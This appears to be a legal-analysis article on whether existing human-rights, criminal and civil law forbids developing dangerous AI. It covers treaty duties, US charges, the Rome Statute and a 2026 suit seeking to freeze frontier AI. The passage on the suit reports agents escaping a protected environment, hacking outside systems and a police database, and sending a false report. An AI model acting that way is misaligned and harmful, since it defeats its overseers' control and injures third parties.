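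The committee's statement on nuclear weapons gives campaigners limited support. It said that states must do all this "in accordance with their international obligations", which ties the demand to existing law on disarmament. It also concerns weapons built to destroy, whereas companies build general AI for many purposes. The nuclear powers have kept their arsenals regardless. In 1993 the committee rejected a complaint by thousands of people in the Netherlands about the planned deployment of nuclear cruise missiles there, finding that they were not victims of a violation and did not face an imminent one.

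A paragraph on autonomous weapons is closer to what PauseAI wants. The committee says such systems should not be "developed and put into operation" unless it has been established that their use would comply with the right to life. PauseAI similarly proposes that developers of powerful models first guarantee safety. But the committee was discussing weapons, and it gave this as its view of what states should do.

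Outside the field of weapons, the duty is usually to regulate. The committee asks for "reasonable, positive measures that do not impose disproportionate burdens". In *Budayeva v. Russia* (2008), a case about a mudslide, the European Court said that states must regulate the licensing, setting up, operation, security and supervision of dangerous activities. A licensing system for large training runs would fit this description well. The committee also wants states to have contingency plans for disasters such as massive cyberattacks, and a government could prepare these plans without restricting AI.

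The right to life could require a halt if regulation clearly could not work. Druzin and colleagues come close to this view when they write that, if nobody can design AI to respect the right to life, states must reconsider whether AI programs are compatible with it. They also suggest that governments withhold permission to market AI products until developers fully understand the products' possible harms. That rule would be very demanding, but it might not cover the danger that worries campaigners most, which is a model escaping control inside the company before anyone sells it. To order a halt, judges would have to accept that the danger is grave and that every lesser safeguard is inadequate. On present evidence, they would more likely let governments choose the safeguards.

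### Companies, courts and campaigners' language

Reichstadter's claim that no company has "a right" to endanger his family does not fit the treaty, which binds states. Druzin and colleagues concede that international human-rights law does not oblige private companies to guard against extinction. Under the UN's Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, companies should respect human rights, but the principles are not binding. Stop AI's complaint that the US government refuses to protect people is much closer to the legal argument. PauseAI asks for regulation and international cooperation, which is roughly what Druzin and colleagues say states owe, but presents them as good policy instead of an existing duty.

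Even a sound claim would be difficult to enforce against the United States, the country that matters most for AI development. When the US ratified the ICCPR, it declared the treaty's rights non-self-executing, so people cannot rely on them directly in American courts without further legislation. Individuals can't bring complaints against the US to the Human Rights Committee either, because it has not accepted that procedure. The US has accepted the committee's authority over disputes between states, so another state that has done the same could complain. But governments have almost never used such procedures, and the committee cannot impose sanctions.

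The US also disputes that its duties under the treaty extend to people abroad, who would account for most of the deaths in an AI catastrophe. General Comment 36 extends those duties to anyone whose right to life a state's activities affect directly and foreseeably. Northeastern University School of Law's *UN Human Rights Committee Clarifies, Expands Guidance on Right to Life* (2018) said this arguably expands the usual test of jurisdiction, which is whether the state has control over the person. China, the other leading AI power, signed the ICCPR but has never ratified it.

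A claim against Britain may be more promising. Britain belongs to the European Convention on Human Rights, whose court issues binding judgments, and Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. A claimant would still face the problems of evidence and victim status, but there would be a court that could hear the case.

### Whether the argument stretches rights too far

Some human-rights lawyers worry about "rights inflation", the multiplication of rights until each carries less weight. General Comment 36 already lists traffic accidents, substance abuse and homelessness among the conditions that states should address. If every serious danger becomes a potential violation, governments may stop treating violations as exceptional, and opponents of almost any new technology could try to block it in court. Supporters of the AI argument can reply that they are not asking for a new right, since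 protection from being killed is the core of the right to life, and that the requirement that measures be reasonable already excludes fanciful claims. This reply is strong if the evidence of danger is good, but weak if it relies on the size of the imagined harm to make up for poor evidence, an approach the German court rejected.

Yuval Shany's view carries particular weight because he was the committee's rapporteur for General Comment 36. During the drafting he insisted that states must deal with the causes of a violation and not wait until the last minute, a remark that Druzin and colleagues quote in support of their case. But in *Need for and Feasibility of an International AI Bill of Human Rights*, Shany (2025) warns against "over-extending and over-loading current human rights norms" to deal with AI. He also finds that enforcement through individual victims is largely ineffective when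 AI's harms are dispersed and hard to trace. He plainly thinks that existing law leaves gaps, since he recommends a new set of AI rights, developed initially through non-binding standards. He concentrates on matters such as data protection, bias and accountability.

In Verfassungsblog's *Narrow Rules are not Enough* (2022), Ondrej Bajgar and Jan Horenovsky proposed filling one of these gaps by making the producers of autonomous AI legally responsible for preventing violations of basic rights, including harms that no specific rule had anticipated. They acknowledge that this goes beyond how human-rights law is understood today. Their proposal would give campaigners a direct claim against companies, which they now lack, but legislators would have to enact it.

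The UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, told the Human Rights Council in September 2026 that advanced AI could pose an existential risk to humanity, and called on the countries that host its development to agree on red lines, according to The Next Web's *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (2026). A week later he wrote in an open letter that companies' self-regulation was "nowhere near sufficient", Global Issues reported. Türk can put pressure on governments, but he cannot rule that one of them has broken the ICCPR. His appeal also implies that states have not yet agreed on red lines.

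## Whether current criminal and civil law forbids building dangerous AI

Criminal and civil law, unlike human-rights treaties, bind companies and their executives directly. Stop AI's term "attempted murder" is inaccurate because that offense does not cover a company that knowingly risks everyone's death but wants nobody to die and has not yet caused a disaster. The closest offense is reckless endangerment, but neither Congress nor California has enacted a general version of it.

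### What American criminal law requires

| Charge | What prosecutors must prove | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Murder | An unlawful killing with malice | A death |
| Attempted murder | Intent to kill and a direct step towards killing | Intent to kill |
| Reckless endangerment | Conscious disregard of a substantial and unjustified risk of death or serious injury | A general statute in federal or California law; elsewhere, agreement about the risk |
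| Domestic terrorism | Dangerous acts that already break criminal law and appear intended to coerce the public or a government | An underlying crime and a coercive purpose |
| Treason | Waging war on the United States or aiding its enemies | A war or an enemy |
| Seditious conspiracy | An agreement to overthrow or oppose the government by force | An agreement to use force |

A killing can be murder in California even if the killer hoped that nobody would die. Jurors may convict someone who did something dangerous to life despite knowing the danger, and prosecutors have long used this rule against drunk drivers. An executive who had warned of extinction could be at serious risk of a murder charge if a model then killed people. But attempted murder requires intent to kill, so recklessness that would support a murder charge after a death is not attempted murder if nobody has died. The quotations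 that Stop AI collects suggest that AI executives fear extinction, which is evidence against such intent.

Companies can also commit homicide through carelessness. In 2020 the Californian utility PG&E pleaded guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter over a wildfire started by its equipment. Homicide charges could not be brought after human extinction, so this liability offers little reassurance to people worried about that risk.

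Reckless endangerment would fill this gap because it doesn't require anyone to be hurt. The Model Penal Code, a template that many state legislatures have followed, makes it a misdemeanor to recklessly do something that "places or may place" another person in danger of death or serious injury. New York has a similar offense. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, punishes only particular kinds of endangerment, such as reckless driving and putting a child at risk. A prosecutor in another state could try to argue that the danger reaches people there. They would still have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the risk was substantial and unjustified, which would be very hard because experts are so divided.

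Section 387 of the California Penal Code applies to companies and managers who know of a serious concealed danger in a product or business practice and fail to warn regulators and employees. It punishes secrecy, though, and AI executives publicly discuss the risk of extinction. California also makes it a misdemeanor to create a public nuisance, which means harming the health or property of a considerable number of people. This is the closest the state comes to a general offense of endangering the public, and public nuisance also appears in the civil suits.

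Campaigners' sympathizers have asked the same question about federal law. In one online exchange, someone described a company whose staff know that the AGI they are building may cause extinction, but intend no harm and tell nobody outside the company. The questioner felt that this ought to be illegal, as reckless endangerment or even under anti-terrorism law, and asked how much expert agreement a court would need to call an activity dangerous. Someone replied that the definition of domestic terrorism would not cover the company. In a further comment, someone suggested that it might, because a company with AGI could become more powerful than governments and so influence them "by intimidation". The participants said they were not lawyers.

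The reply was right. Becoming powerful is different from intending to intimidate, and the definition covers only acts that already violate another criminal law, so it can't make lawful research a crime. Domestic terrorism is also not a federal offense in itself, because Congress defined the term mainly for use in other provisions.

*The AI x-risk lawsuit waiting to happen*, whose author isn't a lawyer either, answers "yes and no" to whether building a technology that could kill huge numbers of people is already illegal. It says that laws against endangerment and public nuisance exist, but that the bar for using them in the United States seems to be high. This summary is fair, except that it overstates how widely available endangerment law is.

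The case for treason or sedition is weaker still. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, has remarked that AI executives might plausibly gain the power to stage a coup against the US government. *AI Labs Wouldn't be Convicted of Treason or Sedition*, whose author states no legal qualifications, begins with that remark and gives three reasons why the companies would nevertheless escape conviction. The First Amendment protects talk about disruptive AGI unless it is meant to produce imminent lawless action and likely to do so. Treason requires a confession in open court or two witnesses to the same overt act, and the United States has convicted fewer than twelve people of it. Courts also won't infer a conspiracy by "piling inference upon inference".

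The conclusion is correct, but the first two reasons matter less than the author suggests. A prosecutor would charge executives with building the system and use their speeches only as evidence of intent, which the First Amendment allows. Witnesses would be easy to find, since hundreds of employees watch a large model being trained. The charges fail because nobody is waging war or has agreed to use force. One reader asked whether any meaningful group had ever expected such convictions. The author replied that it had simply seemed that nobody should be allowed to gain more power than the government.

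### International crimes and the ecocide proposal

The Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that created the International Criminal Court, covers crimes on the scale campaigners have in mind. A crime against humanity is a listed act, such as murder, committed knowingly as part of a widespread or systematic attack on civilians. The attack need not be military, but it must follow a state's or organization's policy of committing such acts. A company that sells a product that might escape its control has no policy of attacking civilians.

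Genocide requires an intent to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group "as such". A developer who caused human extinction by accident would lack this intent, even though extinction would destroy every such group.

Article 30 of the statute is the biggest obstacle, because it generally requires both intent and knowledge. A person must mean to cause the result or be aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". The court's judges held in 2009, in the case of Congolese politician Jean-Pierre Bemba, that this excludes recklessness and requires near certainty. Even an executive who thought AI would probably cause extinction might not meet that standard.

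Article 25 gives the court jurisdiction only over individuals, so it could try Altman but not OpenAI. The United States is not a party to the statute, but the court can still try Americans for crimes committed in a member country such as Britain. Even then, the case would fail for lack of intent. Article 22 forbids judges to extend the definition of a crime by analogy, so they can't stretch one to cover AI development.

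Member states could add a new crime to the Rome Statute, which might be worded like the proposed crime of ecocide. In 2021 a panel of lawyers convened by the Stop Ecocide Foundation defined ecocide as unlawful or wanton acts committed with knowledge of a "substantial likelihood of severe and either widespread or long-term damage" to the environment. Prosecutors would not have to show that the damage had happened or that anyone wanted it. Vanuatu, Fiji and Samoa formally proposed adding ecocide to the statute in 2024.

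A drafter could replace environmental damage with mass death in the panel's definition of ecocide and get a crime much like the one Reichstadter accuses the companies of. It would still be difficult to prove. Lawyers would argue over whether the 5% median estimate that PauseAI cites is a substantial likelihood. Under the panel's definition, an act that breaks no other law must also be "wanton", which means recklessly disregarding damage that would clearly outweigh the expected benefits. AI companies would cite cures for diseases among those benefits. Extinction would outweigh any benefit if it were certain, but jurists have no settled way to weigh a small chance of it. Campaigners are also far from having such a law, since even the ecocide proposal, which is better developed, would need the support of two-thirds of the court's member states.

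### The November 2026 suit against five developers

A civil court can order a company to stop an activity without proof that anyone committed a crime. On November 12, 2026, four nonprofits asked the Superior Court in San Francisco for such an order against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division. The plaintiffs are Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI. Neither PauseAI nor Stop AI is among them. Matthew Platkin, a former attorney general of New Jersey, filed the case.

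They sued under California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practices. A plaintiff can use it to enforce other laws, by arguing that a company which breaks them in the course of business is also competing unfairly. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the nonprofits call unlawful:

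- letting AI systems recursively improve themselves;
- developing AGI or superintelligence;
- deploying advanced systems that pose catastrophic risks;
- deploying systems that hack other people's computers;
- deploying systems that can escape their developers' control.

The second item makes this the most serious attempt so far to have a court declare that building AGI is already illegal. Because no statute expressly prohibits it, the nonprofits rely heavily on the argument that the companies are creating a public nuisance.

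Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) opens with harm that has already occurred. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) escaped a protected environment and hacked an outside platform, and OpenAI noticed days later. The nonprofits add that other agents broke into an Australian government health database and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police.

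The complaint then cites executives' warnings, as Stop AI did in its press releases. Amodei put the chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly" at about 25%. Musk spoke of "civilization destruction". The nonprofits also quote Altman's line about the end of the world, which they date to 2015 and source to a 2024 Stanford article rather than a recording. They also cite Anthropic's stock-market filing of November 10, in which the company said that a catastrophic AI incident might cause more harm than the whole insurance industry could cover. The filing is better evidence than an interview because companies can be liable for misleading statements in such filings, but lawyers draft the risk section to include almost anything that might go wrong.

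Like the quotations Stop AI collected, these warnings are better evidence that the speakers knew of a risk than that the harm is likely. Amodei's estimate covers AI built by any developer and includes many bad outcomes short of extinction. Swenson (2026), in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, noted that it left a 3 in 4 chance of things going well.

According to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026), the nonprofits want a court order barring the companies from developing or deploying any system more capable than their best one on the day of filing, and from letting AI systems autonomously conduct or direct research into more capable ones. Existing products could stay on sale. A judge would need a way to decide which of two models is more capable when one is better at chemistry and the other at programming.

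The strongest evidence is of hacking, which is illegal and has already happened, but a court could address it with a narrow order requiring the companies to contain their agents better. To order a stop to all progress, the judge would have to accept that containment can't work. The nonprofits argue that the companies don't understand their own systems and have no reliable way of controlling them, but a San Francisco judge may be reluctant to settle that scientific dispute.

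Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reported that Meta declined to comment on the suit and the other companies did not immediately respond. By mid-November no defendant had filed a response and the court had not ruled. Lawyers seem to have been skeptical of the idea even before the nonprofits sued. In Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?*, attorneys answered "not so fast" to the question of whether anyone could sue before disaster strikes.

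### Whether a court can act before the disaster

In an earlier case that illustrates the doubts, Tamlyn Hunt, an AI safety advocate in Hawaii, sued OpenAI without a lawyer to keep its products out of the state until it adopted safety measures. OpenAI replied that nuisance law does not apply to "potential and abstract harm" from a lawful product and that Hunt was raising policy questions unfit for a court, according to MLex's *OpenAI seeks to dismiss Hawaii lawsuit over safety commitments* (2025). In September 2025 a federal judge dismissed the case because Hunt lacked standing, the personal stake that entitles someone to sue. The judge reasoned that the injuries were speculative and that expertise in AI safety doesn't give a person such a stake, according to midpage's *Hunt v. OpenAI, Inc* (2025). The judge let Hunt amend four of the five claims. Hunt did so and asked for an immediate order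 against AI in Hawaii, and the judge told OpenAI to respond to that request, according to Mealey's *Judge Wants OpenAI’s Response To Motion For Restraining Order* (2025). The final outcome is unknown.

The nonprofits have a better chance of getting past this stage. They sued in a state court, where the federal rules on standing don't apply, and they say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the dangers of AI. In 2023 California's supreme court ruled that this kind of loss is enough for an organization to sue under the Unfair Competition Law.

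They also have an answer to OpenAI's point about lawful products. In 2017 a California appeal court held three companies liable for a public nuisance because they or their predecessors had promoted lead paint for use in homes knowing it was dangerous, even though selling it had been legal. In that case, though, the paint had already poisoned children. Courts can stop a nuisance before it causes harm, but they usually want to be sure that the harm is coming. The companies can add that California passed a law on advanced AI in 2025 which requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but doesn't require them to stop. The nonprofits can reply that not forbidding something is different from permitting it, as California's courts have said about this statute.

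State governments are better placed than either Hunt or the nonprofits, because they can enforce consumer law without showing an injury of their own. The Florida Department of Legal Affairs sued OpenAI in June 2026, alleging that ChatGPT had helped mass shooters and encouraged suicides. In September the state asked the judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and the request was still pending in mid-November. Eight more states sued in October, seeking an order against self-improving AI unless OpenAI can ensure that it is aligned with human values. Claims Journal reported that, after Florida's request, OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models until it had further safeguards. No court had ordered the pause, and OpenAI did not attribute it to the lawsuit.

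Companies that agree to slow down can also be sued. AI users in Florida and California accuse Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google of illegally restraining competition by agreeing to "pace the frontier", according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*. Whatever the merits of that case, companies that wanted to stop together would face less legal risk if a statute required them to stop.

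### The case for a new law, and how to word it

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has warned about superintelligence for over two decades and is not a lawyer, doesn't rely on existing law. He wrote in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026) that "there ought to be a law" against pushing AI capabilities any further towards superintelligence. He wants a treaty under which governments would gather the specialized chips that train and run large AI models into a limited number of data centers and allow their use only under international supervision.

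Yudkowsky argues that a ban has to work everywhere, because a superintelligence built in Iceland would kill people in California just as surely as one built there. If a government ruined one AI company, the company's rivals would buy the chips instead, and an executive who tried to shut a laboratory down would be replaced. Stopping 5% of AI research would not save 5% of the people. For this reason, he thinks unlawful violence would be useless as well as wrong. The same reasoning suggests that the nonprofits' suit would have a limited effect, since even a complete victory would leave developers in China free to continue.

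Yudkowsky acknowledges that such a law depends on force, up to an airstrike on an illegal data center if diplomacy fails. He argues that this differs from terrorism because people and governments can learn the rules in advance and avoid the punishment, a defense that works only if the rules are clear.

In an online debate about banning AGI, a technology lawyer complained that campaigners often define a ban by its outcome, such as preventing "systems that could cause extinction". The lawyer has done corporate work for multinational technology companies and some human-rights work, but is not an American lawyer. Such a definition doesn't tell legislators what the ban covers, and a company's in-house lawyers would soon find a way around it. The objection is stronger in the United States, where courts can strike down a criminal statute as unconstitutional if it is too vague to tell people what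 it forbids. The lawyer praised some PauseAI advocates for being more specific and asking for a halt at the current level of capability.

One commenter replied that a slogan does not have to be as precise as a statute. The US assault weapons ban of 1994 had a simple name, but its text listed particular models and features, and limited magazines to ten rounds. The lawyer agreed that campaigns can be simple, as long as campaigners have thresholds ready when a legislator asks for them.

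Another commenter drew the opposite lesson from the same law, and argued that its precise wording missed the goal of reducing deaths because many of the listed features had more to do with a gun's appearance than its deadliness. This commenter, who had worked in fields close to national security, preferred the approach used for nuclear weapons, which would mean publishing a long list of forbidden activities and making clear that any new route to superintelligence is forbidden too. The lawyer thought a ban written this way would fail, because companies had repeatedly watered down even the European Union's voluntary code for general-purpose AI and would fight harder over binding rules.

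A limit on computing power, like the one PauseAI proposes, is easy to check, but better algorithms could make it obsolete. The second commenter noted that within about four months of OpenAI announcing its first reasoning model, university researchers could add similar abilities to an existing model for under $5,000. A ban on anything that might cause extinction would not have that problem, but a developer who sincerely believed its model was safe could not know whether it was breaking the law. Legislators could combine the two approaches by setting a numerical threshold and letting a regulator lower it as methods improve.
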